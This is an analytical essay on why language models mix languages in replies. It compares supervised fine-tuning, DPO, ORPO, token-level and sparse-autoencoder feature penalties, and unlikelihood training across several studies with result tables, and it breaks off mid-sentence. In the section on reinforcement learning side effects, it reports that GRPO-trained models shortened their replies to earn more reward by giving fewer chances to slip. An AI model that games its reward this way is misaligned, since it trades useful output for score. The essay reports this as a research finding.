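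Among AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the typical error has changed. *BabelArena* (2026) examined 2,000 agent runs in which the text shown to the user was not consistently in the user's language, and English accounted for 91.2% of the switches. Many were stock phrases such as "Let me check the weather now", which the agent wrote just before using a tool. The researchers suspect that these phrases come from the training data. If so, the model learned them from examples, and SFT on more such examples would reinforce them.

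Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often reason in one language and answer in another. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen3 model mostly answered in the user's language but often reasoned in English or Chinese when the question was in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B also answers mostly in the user's language while reasoning almost entirely in English. When the reasoning is in a different language from the question, the model has to switch languages to answer in the user's language.

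### The probability that remains

The Command R experiment shows that data can make a large difference when the loss stays the same. Every SFT run used the same loss, so comparing the runs can't rule out a weakness in the loss that affects them all.

Stray words could be a weakness of this view. An English-centred training set explains why the stray word in a Japanese sentence is usually English, and sampling explains how a word with a small probability gets chosen. Neither explains why the word still had that probability after SFT on Japanese replies, so this view depends on the others for that part. The softmax pushes a token down less as the token becomes less likely, which could account for a small remaining probability. It can't account for positions where the wrong-language token is still the model's first choice, because the push would be strong there. In those cases, either the training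 examples contained the same mixing or SFT never trained on similar prefixes.

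## Is fine-tuning on correct-language replies enough by itself?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on Korean prompts with purely Korean replies, then counts the wrong-language text it writes. If the softmax puts real pressure on wrong tokens during SFT, this training should remove most of the language mixing, at least on prompts like those in training; otherwise, much of it should remain. Lee and colleagues and Choo and colleagues both trained models this way. Each group used SFT only as a comparison for its own method, which adds an explicit penalty, so neither had a reason to overstate how well SFT works.

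### Clean Korean examples with and without a penalty

Lee and colleagues started from two small instruction-tuned models that can write some Korean, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo2 with 7 billion. Their training set came from a Korean translation of OIG, a collection of English instructions and answers. Each of the roughly 10,000 examples had a Korean prompt, a chosen reply in Korean and a rejected reply in English. They kept only examples where the chosen reply was entirely Korean and neither reply was much longer than the other. In a second dataset, they made the rejected replies by inserting English or Chinese words at random places in Korean text.

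They trained for three passes through the data with ORPO, which adds a penalty on the rejected reply to the SFT loss on the chosen one. Each model then answered 1,000 prompts three times at each of three temperatures.

The paper's main table compares ORPO only with the starting models. For OLMo2 at temperature 1.2, ORPO raised the average LPR, here the share of sentences at least 90% in Korean, from 30% to 99%. But ORPO also trains on 10,000 clean Korean replies, so this comparison can't show what the penalty contributed. The table below adds results from a comparison in the appendix that can, and gives the average LPR in percent.

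| Model and temperature | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 0.7 | 96.81 | 99.94 | 97.05 | 99.96 |
| SmolLM2, 1.0 | 94.96 | 100.00 | 97.80 | 100.00 |
| SmolLM2, 1.2 | 84.34 | 99.93 | 96.29 | 99.99 |
| OLMo2, 0.7 | 93.79 | 99.88 | 98.47 | 99.92 |
| OLMo2, 1.0 | 86.84 | 99.97 | 97.91 | 99.95 |
| OLMo2, 1.2 | 30.44 | 99.15 | 88.97 | 98.81 |

SFT achieved essentially all of the improvement without training on any rejected replies. In five of the six rows, SFT and ORPO are both so close to 100% that a penalty on rejected replies could add almost nothing. The last row leaves a little room for improvement, and SFT did slightly better than ORPO on it.

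This is evidence against the hypothesis that the models mixed languages because nothing penalised it. Removing the penalty made almost no difference, but adding Korean examples made a very large one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ORPO matches or only slightly exceeds SFT, but they still credit the penalty in their conclusion.

These averages could hide a small benefit from the penalty. For OLMo2 at temperature 0.7, about 0.04% of tokens were not Korean after SFT, and about 0.02% after ORPO. If replies were 100 tokens long and each flawed reply had one stray token, 4% of replies would be flawed after SFT and 2% after ORPO, a difference users might notice. But at temperature 1.2, the rate was 0.30% for SFT and 0.38% for ORPO, so the advantage isn't consistent.

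DPO, which trained on explicit negative examples, did worst of the three. On SmolLM2 at temperature 0.7, it lowered the share of Korean tokens from 98.2% to 97.6%. This result is weak evidence because Lee and colleagues ran DPO with a different optimiser, half the batch size and about twice as many updates, although they describe the conditions as identical. DPO also has no SFT term, so training can succeed by making English replies much less probable without making Korean ones more probable.

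The comparison between SFT and ORPO is more informative because ORPO keeps the SFT loss at full weight and adds a penalty. But the penalty's weight was only 0.1, which Hong and colleagues found too small to make rejected responses less probable in Mistral 7B. A heavier penalty might have helped or hurt more visibly.

### What a gap in the loss can show

The best evidence for the penalty comes from probabilities instead of generated text. Lee and colleagues compared each model's loss on clean Korean replies with its loss on wrong-language replies to the same prompts, using a third dataset, HC3, that they had not trained on. ORPO produced the widest gap of any method, 0.84 for SmolLM2 and 4.68 for OLMo2. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical token in a clean reply was about 2.3 times as probable as one in a wrong-language reply for SmolLM2, and about 108 times as probable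 for OLMo2.

So the penalty changed the underlying distribution in a way that SFT did not, even though the two kinds of model wrote almost equally clean Korean. This is possible because the loss on a stored reply is an average over all its tokens, and most tokens in an English reply follow other English tokens.

Two models might each begin a reply to a Korean prompt in English 0.1% of the time. On a stored 50-token English reply, the first model gives each token after the first a probability of 0.3, and the second gives each 0.003. The average loss per token on that reply is 1.3 for the first model and 5.8 for the second. The second model's gap is wider by 4.5, about the size of the whole gap in OLMo2, even though both models start replies in English equally often.

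A wide gap could still help users, because a model that gives English continuations little probability may return to Korean sooner after a slip. Clean Korean examples do not directly train it to do this. The gap could also mean that the model has become worse at English, which the paper does not test. Its only check for side effects was a set of Korean multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, history and vocabulary, on which the starting models, SFT and ORPO scored about the same. The gap is also harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the rejected HC3 replies were entirely English or Korean with foreign words mixed in.

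The gap also matters in the argument that Lee and colleagues draw from pretraining, because a loss that falls on both clean and mixed replies doesn't show which kind the model is more likely to produce. Suppose the loss per token falls from 5.0 to 3.0 on a clean 50-token reply and from 5.5 to 3.5 on a version with five foreign words. The mixed version becomes far more probable, but the clean version is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as probable as the mixed one both before and after. If the five foreign words account for the whole difference, each is on average about 150 times less probable than the Korean word it replaced.

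They also report that, for OLMo2, the gap was no wider in the larger model than in the smaller one. This suggests that size alone does not strengthen the preference, though the gap could still be large in both models. Even the gap is hard to interpret when the rejected reply is entirely in English, because a model trained mostly on English will predict English text well whatever the prompt.

SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, and three passes through 10,000 clean examples were enough to bring OLMo2 from 30% to 99%. So the form of the loss can't be the only reason the model was prone to mixing after pretraining.

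### A penalty on the first wrong token

Choo and colleagues tested a larger range of models and languages. Their own method, token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), penalises wrong-language tokens at the point where a reply first goes wrong:

1. The current model answers a training prompt. If the answer contains no wrong-language word, the program discards it.
2. Otherwise, the program goes back to the first wrong-language token and lists the 16 tokens that the model considered most probable at that position.
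3. The model continues each of the 16 candidates for three more tokens, since one character can take several tokens to write, and a detector labels the result as clean or mixed.
4. Training raises the clean candidates and lowers the mixed ones, while a further term keeps the model close to its original state.

The size of each push, called the advantage, is

Aᵢ = pᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) / Z

where pᵢ is the candidate's probability, Rᵢ its reward, μ the average reward weighted by probability, and Z a constant that makes the absolute values of all the advantages add up to 1. The upward pushes therefore always add up to 0.5 and the downward ones to −0.5.

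The earlier example with two Korean words, an English word and a Chinese word shows how TLPO differs from SFT. TLPO has no target, so it treats both Korean words as clean. As before, the table assumes that training can change the logits freely and takes one step of size 1.

| | Korean target | Korean synonym | English word | Chinese word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
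| Push on the logit, SFT | +0.40 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Push on the logit, TLPO | +0.35 | +0.15 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Probability after SFT | 0.729 | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| Probability after TLPO | 0.679 | 0.230 | 0.057 | 0.034 |

TLPO lowers the probability of the wrong-language words more than SFT does and barely lowers the synonym's, as we would expect from an explicit negative signal.

Choo and colleagues say that making the pushes proportional to probability helps preserve the relative probabilities of the valid tokens. But in the example, the target goes from 2.4 to 2.9 times as probable as the synonym because it gets the bigger push. Equal pushes would have kept the ratio fixed. Still, the weighted version preserved accuracy better than the alternatives in their tests, so the design may work for some other reason.

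### When English words are allowed

Choo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral-8B and Gemma 3 4B separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, for 16 runs per method. They checked the language of the replies on five sets of prompts and general ability on ten tests. The table shows the average response pass rate (RPR), which is the share of replies with no wrong-language word, and the average accuracy. In the first two columns, English words do not count as errors.

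| Training | RPR, English allowed | Accuracy | RPR, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

With English allowed, SFT removed 74% of the flawed replies, TLPO 76%, DPO about half and ORPO less than a fifth. On Qwen3, ORPO increased the share of flawed replies from 3.0% to 4.3%. Training on good examples alone therefore removed stray Russian or Japanese words from Korean replies about as well as TLPO, the best method with explicit penalties, and clearly better than DPO or ORPO.

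Differences in training data partly explain why DPO and ORPO did worse than SFT. For SFT, Choo and colleagues used ready-made answers to between 62,000 and 66,000 prompts per language. For DPO and ORPO, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the model and paired a clean one with a mixed one. If a model mixes languages in only 3% of its answers, about 39% of prompts will have a mixed answer among the 16, and the rest yield no pair. The model could also already write the clean answers, so learning them would change it less.

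General preference training can make this kind of error more common. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, studied replies to prompts that mix Korean and English. They counted replies containing characters from an unrelated script, such as Cyrillic or Japanese, at successive stages of training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. On Korean prompts with some English nouns, such characters appeared in 0.2% of replies from the pretrained model, 1.9% after SFT, 7.8% after SFT and DPO, and 10.3% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Differences in reply length may account for some of the rise. But the DPO and reinforcement learning stages both used negative signals, and the errors increased at each, as stray words had in the preference-tuned versions of Command R.

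A penalty aimed at language worked better. Oh and colleagues gave the DPO-trained model another round of DPO on 1,079 pairs whose rejected replies were in the wrong one of the prompt's two languages. For English sentences with some Korean nouns, where the user would expect an English reply, the share of replies mainly in English rose from 57% to 66%. With Chinese nouns, it rose from 32% to 49%, although the pairs contained no Chinese. On harder prompts, with an instruction in one language about a passage in the other, the share fell from 48% to 44% where the user would expect English. These scores measure only the main language of a reply, not stray words in another language. Because the researchers did not try SFT on the chosen replies alone, the gains could have come from either the chosen or the rejected replies.

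### When English words count as errors

The last two columns of the table show the opposite pattern. SFT lowered the RPR from 63% to 47%, while all three methods with explicit penalties raised it. At first glance, this is the strongest evidence so far that positive examples are not enough. Choo and colleagues suggest that enforcing strict language constraints through SFT can lead to "unstable alignment".

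But their SFT runs do not seem to have enforced any such constraint. The SFT models' scores on all ten accuracy tests are the same in both settings to two decimal places. The DPO, ORPO and TLPO models' scores differ between the settings, and the untrained models' scores differ slightly. The researchers apparently trained one set of SFT models and scored its replies under both rules. The other methods used training signals that marked English as wrong, whereas SFT used the same examples as before.

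Those examples come from Bactrian-X, a public dataset in 52 languages. Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) machine-translated English instructions into the other languages and generated answers to them with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in April 2023. They describe no step that removed English words from the answers. Choo and colleagues filtered out prompts with foreign characters, but their filter did not cover the answers. Neither paper reports how many English words were left.

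The results themselves suggest that there were many. On prompts written in the target language, SFT had opposite effects on two kinds of foreign word:

| Replies to prompts in the target language | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| With a word from a language other than English | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| With any foreign word, including English | 16.5% | 37.3% |

The prompts, the models and the loss were the same in both rows. SFT has no explicit penalty on either English or Russian words, so a missing penalty can't explain the difference. The cross-entropy gradient can, because it moves a token's probability towards its share of the training examples. That share was presumably close to zero for Russian words in Korean answers, but not for English ones. About 1.9% of the words in the SFT models' replies to these prompts were errors, nearly all of them English. If this explanation is right,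 English words should appear in the Bactrian-X answers at a broadly similar rate.

Lee and colleagues' results support this reading. They also counted English as an error, but they trained only on replies that were entirely Korean, and SFT brought the share of Korean tokens to between 99.7% and 100%. Ye and colleagues compared versions of multilingual SFT and found frequent language confusion only in the one whose training prompts and answers were often in different languages. Marchisio and colleagues had also found that language confusion in Command R depended on the choice of examples.

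Contaminated answers may not explain everything. One test gives a grade-school mathematics problem in English, with an instruction in the target language to reason and answer in that language. On these prompts, SFT cut the RPR from 60% to 30%, and only about half the words were in the target language. That is far too much English to be stray words copied from the answers. The prompt filter had removed prompts containing English text, so SFT never lowered the probability of English after prefixes like these.

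However, DPO, ORPO and TLPO used the same filtered training prompts and raised the RPR on the same mathematics problems to 75%, 72% and 85%, respectively. Their signal against English carried over to a kind of prompt that was absent from training. This is evidence for explicit penalties, though it would be stronger if the SFT answers had contained no English.

The penalties did not solve the problem either. When a prompt in English asked for a reply in another language, even the best methods left at least one word of English or another wrong language in more than 40% of replies. DPO also seems to have changed the type of error. On prompts in the target language, it reduced the share of flawed replies from 16.5% to 12.1%, but the share of wrong-language words rose from 0.35% to 4.1%. If all replies were equally long, about 2% of the words in a flawed reply would have been wrong before training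 and about a third afterwards. A few runs that went badly wrong could produce this average. With TLPO, flawed replies became much rarer and the typical flaw stayed small.

### Wrong-language tokens that received no training signal

At each error, TLPO trains on 16 tokens from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and Choo and colleagues examined how this affected the rest. In a controlled test with 8 candidates per position, they chose 100 prompts for which exactly three of the eight were in the wrong language. Training lowered the probability of those three and of the next seven wrong-language tokens, which were not candidates. Outside the top 16 tokens, the fully trained models gave less total probability to wrong-language tokens and more to clean ones.

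Unlike SFT, TLPO puts no direct push on the logit of any token outside the list in its first update, because the upward and downward pushes that the advantage gives the candidates cancel out. If training could change each logit independently, all the tokens outside the list would therefore gain or lose probability by the same factor. Instead, the clean tokens outside the list gained probability and the wrong-language ones lost it.

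The difference must come from parameters that the tokens share. Choo and colleagues conjecture that the models have components specific to each language, so suppressing a few Ukrainian words also weakens the component that supports other Ukrainian words. Nie and colleagues' experiment switching off neurons in Llama 3 is consistent with that idea.

The direct push on a wrong-language token with a probability of 0.0001 is tiny under any of these methods. But if a push on one Ukrainian word spreads to other Ukrainian words, an effect that accounts based on a single position leave out, training can suppress thousands of rare tokens by acting on a few common ones. The same spreading may explain how SFT on clean answers could nearly eliminate words from third languages, although no one has measured it for SFT. It could also work in the wrong direction, with a few English words in the training answers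 making many other English words more likely.

### The cost in accuracy

In the study by Choo and colleagues, SFT lowered average accuracy by 7.6 points, while TLPO with English allowed lowered it by 0.3. They attribute the SFT result to a loss of general knowledge, but the detailed scores don't fit that explanation well.

The drop was 2.5 points for Llama and 3.5 for Ministral, but about 12 for Qwen3 and Gemma. Gemma's accuracy on grade-school mathematics in English fell from 77% to 25%, while its accuracy on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, rose from 21% to 39%. Qwen3 scored 75% on MATH before SFT, about 73% after SFT on Arabic or Korean, and about 10% after SFT on Chinese or Japanese. This pattern is hard to explain as a loss of mathematical ability.

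A change in how the models answer seems more likely. The tests call for step-by-step working, but the Bactrian-X answers average only about 134 tokens by one tokeniser's count. An answer that short could end two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through a calculation, and a model trained on short answers may skip the working. An older model wrote the answers, and it may have been worse at some of these tasks than the models trained on them. In the smaller study by Lee and colleagues, SFT on translated answers did no measurable harm, but the study used multiple-choice questions, which would not reveal a loss of step-by-step reasoning.

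DPO and ORPO had one disastrous run each, both on Qwen3 in Japanese, where average accuracy fell from 68% to 34% and 37%. These two runs have a large effect on the comparison. Without that combination of model and language, the averages with English allowed are:

| Training | Average accuracy over the other 15 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| SFT | 50.9% |
| DPO | 57.4% |
| ORPO | 56.3% |
| TLPO | 57.4% |

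TLPO's advantage over DPO in this setting therefore comes from a single failed run. Avoiding such failures is useful, but the paper makes a broader claim, that penalising whole responses generally erodes a model's abilities.

SFT also trained on far more tokens than TLPO. It updated the model on every token of more than 60,000 answers, or several million tokens per run. TLPO updates the model only where an error occurs, so if 4% of answers contain one, a pass through 65,000 prompts provides about 2,600 positions. Training on so few positions gives TLPO less opportunity to damage the model's behaviour. Even so, with only 4 candidate tokens per position, TLPO lowered Llama's accuracy in Korean by 4.4 points, although the RPR stayed above 99%.

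Reinforcement learning on whole replies had its own side effect. When Choo and colleagues tried GRPO, Llama and Ministral soon began to write much shorter replies, and Gemma's shrank by about a quarter. Only Qwen3's stayed the same length. Shorter replies earn more reward because they give a model fewer chances to slip into another language. The researchers left GRPO out of their main comparison because of this shortening.

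To find out whether SFT itself causes the lost accuracy, researchers would have to separate the effect of the loss function from the effect of where the answers come from. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) comes close in a study of multilingual reasoning. SFT on correct solutions from outside the model improved accuracy over the starting model. Fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from a model already trained with reinforcement learning improved it more, and reinforcement learning itself did best. Fine-tuning on the sampled solutions uses only positive examples, so its advantage over ordinary SFT suggests that the difference comes from the data. But those solutions may have passed on some of what the model had learned from negative examples during reinforcement learning.

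The corresponding test for language confusion would need almost no new data, because Choo and colleagues already sampled clean replies from each model to use as the chosen half of their preference pairs. Running SFT on those replies alone, with English filtered out for the strict setting, would show how much of DPO's result depends on the rejected replies. It would also show whether SFT still lowers accuracy when a model learns from its own answers instead of gpt-3.5-turbo's.

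## Does an added penalty on the wrong language reduce mixing further?

If mixed-language replies persist after SFT because nothing penalises them, adding a penalty to an otherwise identical training run should remove them. Lee and colleagues added one through ORPO, but almost no mixed-language replies remained after SFT alone. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in a setting where SFT left more errors. They used five pretrained models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

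### Four ways to train on the same examples

Deng and colleagues chose Chinese, Russian and Korean as the unwanted languages because a program can recognise even a single character of each script. For each language they built a larger and a smaller training set. The larger set has about 100,000 examples each in English and the unwanted language, and about 1,000 in each of eleven other languages. The smaller set has half as many examples in English and the unwanted language, and the same number in the other eleven.

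The test prompts were in some of those other languages. To measure switching to Chinese, for example, the researchers used Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese prompts, sampled eight replies to each, and counted the replies that contained any Chinese character. Each rate comes from roughly 27,600 to 32,400 replies. Stray English words do not count, although English was the most common unwanted language in most of the earlier studies.

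They compared plain SFT with three alternatives. The simplest adds a penalty on the unwanted language's tokens, which applies to every training example outside that language:

loss = cross-entropy + β × (1/T) Σₜ Pₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, Pₜ is the total probability of all the unwanted language's tokens at position t, and β sets the weight. The penalty pushes down the logit of an unwanted token of probability p by β × p × (1 − Pₜ). When Pₜ is small, this is almost the same push as from the unlikelihood loss. When Pₜ is 0.9, the pushes on all the unwanted tokens add up to 0.09β, compared with 0.9 for an unlikelihood term of weight 1. The penalty is therefore weak both where the wrong language is very improbable and where it has nearly all the probability.

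Another alternative runs GRPO on 10,000 prompts after SFT, with the share of words in the right language as the reward. The last, SASFT, penalises the model's internal signals for the unwanted language instead of that language's tokens. The table gives the percentage of replies with unwanted characters, averaged over the three languages and both training sets.

| Model | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | SFT with token penalty | SFT with feature penalty |
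|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| All five | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The token penalty reduced switching in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, language and training set. The feature penalty reduced it in all 30, each time by more than the token penalty did. The largest absolute drop was for Gemma-2-2B with the larger Korean set, where switching fell from 3.45% to 1.18% with the token penalty and to 0.73% with the feature penalty. For Qwen3-1.7B on the same set, it fell from 0.36% to 0.06% and 0.00%, respectively.

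Both failures of the token penalty were on Gemma-2-9B. With the larger set, switching to Chinese rose from 0.78% to 0.96% of replies (about 215 to 265). With the smaller set, switching to Russian rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, a difference of about five replies that could easily be chance.

The feature penalty reduced switching by more than 50% in 23 of the 30 cases, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it calls a reduction of that size consistent. With Llama and the larger Korean set, the penalty lowered switching only from 0.57% to 0.46%, while GRPO lowered it to 0.37%. But GRPO was erratic, and with the smaller Korean set it raised Llama's rate from 0.37% to 0.95%. The percentages printed for GRPO on Qwen3-8B also don't match the rates beside them, so that row of the table is less certain.

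This is better evidence for explicit penalties than the earlier comparisons, because the examples and the SFT loss stayed the same. The absolute gain is small. On average, the token penalty prevented about two flawed replies per thousand, and the feature penalty about four.

### Few examples in the user's language

In this experiment, SFT had few examples in the user's language. A model answering a Thai prompt had trained on about 1,000 Thai examples and up to 100,000 Chinese ones. In the studies by Lee and colleagues and Choo and colleagues, SFT had at least ten times as many examples in the user's language, and it roughly matched the best explicit penalties as long as those examples were clean. The penalties may have made up for a shortage of clean examples. A useful control would have added 10,000 Thai replies to the SFT data instead of a penalty.

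Results from the two training sets support this reading. The larger set has twice as many English and unwanted-language examples but no more Thai or Arabic. After plain SFT, the average switching rate was 0.79% with the larger set and 0.50% with the smaller. Korean characters were more common in all five models after training on the larger set, and more than three times as common in Gemma-2-2B. Longer training could have contributed, but the loss function was the same in both cases, so a missing penalty can't explain the difference.

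### How a sparse autoencoder finds a language

The feature penalty relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network used to read a model's internal state. After each layer, the model holds a vector for the current position. In Qwen3-8B this vector has 4,096 numbers, and individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. The autoencoder approximates the vector as a sum of a small number of directions from a large dictionary. The dictionaries that *Qwen-Scope* provides for this model have about 64,000 directions, of which only 50 or 100 are used for any one vector.

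The calculation for a vector x has three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for every direction, f(x) = W₁x + b₁. This score is the pre-activation.
2. It replaces negative scores with zero, which gives the activations a(x).
3. The decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its activation, to approximate the original vector: W₂a(x) + b₂.

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that the approximation is close while most activations are zero. Researchers call the resulting directions features, and some of them respond mainly to one language. To find the features for Chinese, Deng and colleagues take each feature's average activation on Chinese text and subtract its average on the other languages. A feature that averages 8 on Chinese and 0.3 elsewhere would rank near the top, while a feature for commas would score close to zero.

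In all five models, the Chinese feature's pre-activation rose over the tokens before an unexpected switch to Chinese. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction from the last layer's vector just before the switch, fewer replies switched. Subtracting an English feature had little effect. They also added the Chinese direction at a random position in 100 replies that had contained no Chinese. Some of these replies then switched to Chinese, and more switched when the addition was larger.

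These interventions show that the feature can cause a switch, but they give little evidence about why it became active. The model computes its logits from the last layer's vector, so subtracting a Chinese direction there lowers the logits of Chinese tokens almost directly, and a drop in Chinese output is to be expected.

### From a feature to a penalty

Editing the vector during use requires large changes and extra computation for every reply, so Deng and colleagues moved the correction into training. At each position in an example that isn't in the unwanted language, they add

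λ × Σ max(0, f(x) − α)

to the SFT loss. The sum covers the unwanted language's top two features in each of the last two layers. The threshold α is the feature's usual pre-activation in the language of the example, and λ is a weight of 0.0005 or 0.001, depending on the model.

Suppose the Chinese feature averages −2 in Thai text, and its values at three Thai positions are −3, −1.5 and 4. Before multiplication by λ, the penalties are 0, 0.5 and 6. The penalty is zero when the feature is at or below its average and proportional to the excess when it is above.

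The choice of threshold affected the results. Deng and colleagues also tried α = 0 on two models. On Gemma-2-2B with the larger sets, this raised switching to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%, while using the usual average as the threshold lowered it to 0.22%. Setting α = 0 also reduced switching to Korean less than the token penalty did.

### Why penalising a feature could work better

The formulas suggest that one reason is the size of the push. The token penalty's push is tiny at a position where Chinese has a probability of 0.01%, whereas the feature penalty has a constant slope, so it pushes as strongly against a slight excess as against a large one. The feature penalty can also act at a large share of positions, since a feature will often be somewhat above its own average. This would help explain the poor results with a threshold of zero, which leaves most positions without any push if the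 Chinese feature is usually negative in Thai text.

A single feature can also make many tokens more likely, so lowering it makes thousands of Chinese tokens less likely at once, including those too improbable for the penalty to noticeably lower individually. Choo and colleagues saw a similar effect with TLPO, which also suppressed wrong-language tokens outside its list of candidates.

It may also help that the feature penalty acts before the final prediction. Deng and colleagues found that it worked better when they applied it to several consecutive layers at the end of the network. When they applied it to a single layer, it was generally less effective the earlier that layer was.

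None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations. Some of the feature penalty's advantage could also come from tuning, because the paper describes a search for the best λ but not for the best β.

A variant of the method raises the features of the user's own language whenever they fall below their usual level, instead of lowering the unwanted language's features. Testing it against the original comes close to a direct comparison of positive and negative signals. Deng and colleagues tested the variant on two models with Arabic and Thai prompts. Their reported rates work out to about 64 flawed replies out of nearly 14,000 after plain SFT, 45 with the positive version and 18 with the negative one.

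The negative signal did much better, but it also had more data. It could act on every example outside the unwanted language, including the many English ones, while the positive signal acted only on examples in Arabic or Thai.

The feature penalty had uneven side effects. The paper says that performance usually stayed within one or two points of plain SFT. But after training with the larger Russian set, Gemma-2-9B's score on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with human translations, fell from 30.5 to 22.9. With the larger Korean set, Qwen3-8B's BLEU score fell from 26.4 to 21.8, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 37.4% to 45.7%. The token penalty also caused swings of up to about eight points. Such large changes in both directions suggest that results vary considerably from run to run, so small differences in the switching rates deserve caution too.

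### A missing signal or a fault inside the model

The token penalty adds the explicit negative signal that Hong and colleagues say cross-entropy lacks. On average, it removed about a third of the flawed replies that remained after SFT. But SFT alone had already kept the unwanted script out of at least 96.5% of replies in every setting. Because most of the flawed replies remained even with the penalty, the lack of a token penalty explains at most part of the mixing.

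An overactive Chinese feature could explain how a switch happens, and the missing penalty could explain why training left that feature overactive. The success of the feature penalty therefore does not show that the cause lies inside the model rather than in the training signal, especially since the feature penalty is itself an explicit negative signal. Its success suggests that where a penalty acts can matter as much as whether there is one, which an account based only on token probabilities would miss.

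### When the mistake is too rare to sample

GRPO also penalises mixed replies, but only those it samples, which may explain its weak results. If each reply independently has a 0.64% chance of being mixed, a group of eight contains at least one mixed reply only about 5% of the time. Most of the 10,000 prompts would then give no signal against the unwanted script.

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team tested a remedy for endless repetition, which is a rare mistake like language mixing. They looked for features that were much more active at the last occurrence of a token in a repetitive reply than at the first. Amplifying these features made normal replies repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition.

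The researchers changed the samples in a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. The model wrote all but one of the answers in each group normally, and the researchers amplified the repetition features while it wrote the last. They did not use a feature penalty this time because the same features are active when a model repeats text for good reasons, such as quoting the options in a multiple-choice question.

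This gave every group a repetitive answer to learn from, even when all the normal ones were sound. In three Qwen3 models, repetition fell much faster and further than under ordinary reinforcement learning, which reduced it only modestly. Effects on other abilities were mixed. The largest model's score on multilingual grade-school mathematics rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% under ordinary reinforcement learning, but its instruction-following score fell slightly.

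The Qwen Team had first tried to use features to produce better positive examples. That failed because amplifying a feature doesn't make a model solve a problem correctly and can make its text less fluent. Poor fluency does no harm in an example the model is learning to avoid. The experiment is good evidence that explicit negative examples can help with a rare fault, but it doesn't show whether the same technique would work for stray words.

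### An older result from machine translation

Machine translation researchers had already used unlikelihood training against wrong-language output. Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, used much smaller networks built only for translation, where a tag such as "German" specifies the output language. Every training pair had English on one side, so there were no examples of translation from Chinese into German. When given such a pair of languages, the model often wrote in the wrong language, usually English.

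Zan and colleagues attributed output in the wrong language to teacher forcing. When they gave a model a prefix in the right language, its internal vectors grouped by language, even for language pairs it had never trained on. When the prefix was in the wrong language, the groups overlapped. The language tag could guide the model only until a word in the wrong language appeared.

To create negative examples, they mislabelled training data. For instance, they took a Chinese sentence and its English translation and replaced the "English" tag with "German". The unlikelihood loss then lowered the probability of every token of the English translation after that tag, while the model was still trained on the correctly labelled pair with the ordinary loss. The table gives the percentage of translations in the wrong language for language pairs that were absent from training.

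| Benchmark | Without penalty | With penalty | Human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT-4 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| OPUS-100 | 93.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| WMT-5 | 62.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| TED | 23.2 | 8.4 | 2.9 |

The last column is a guide to the automatic language detector's error rate, so the penalty practically eliminated wrong-language output on IWSLT-4. On the first three benchmarks, the models without the penalty had the same amount of extra training on ordinary pairs, so further training can't explain the gains. On WMT-5, tuning with the penalty took only 0.8 hours on a graphics processor, after 276 hours of original training. On OPUS-100, translation quality began to fall after about 3,000 updates, although it stayed above its starting level.

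These effects are far larger than those in the study by Deng and colleagues, probably because ordinary training had left a much larger gap. That training never showed the model English text after a German tag, so the softmax could not lower the probability of English in that context. The mislabelled pairs added both a penalty and the missing prefixes. Earlier researchers had found that correct translations between Chinese and German would also fill the gap, but such data are scarce for most pairs of languages, while mislabelled data cost nothing.

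Oh and colleagues added a DPO stage to an Olmo model, and its benefits carried over from Korean to Chinese. This raises a similar question about what the model learned from the negative examples.

All the models that Oh and colleagues tested answered in the right language almost every time when the prompt named it, so they could already write in it. Stating the general rule in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's success on the English prompts with Korean nouns from 22% to 97% without any training, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75% to 26%. The DPO stage seems to have taught the Olmo model to infer which language the user wanted, which is a different task from suppressing a stray word in a reply whose language is already settled.

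### When correct answers reward mixing

Reinforcement learning always includes a negative signal, but it may not be aimed at language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and a required format, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the second, R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

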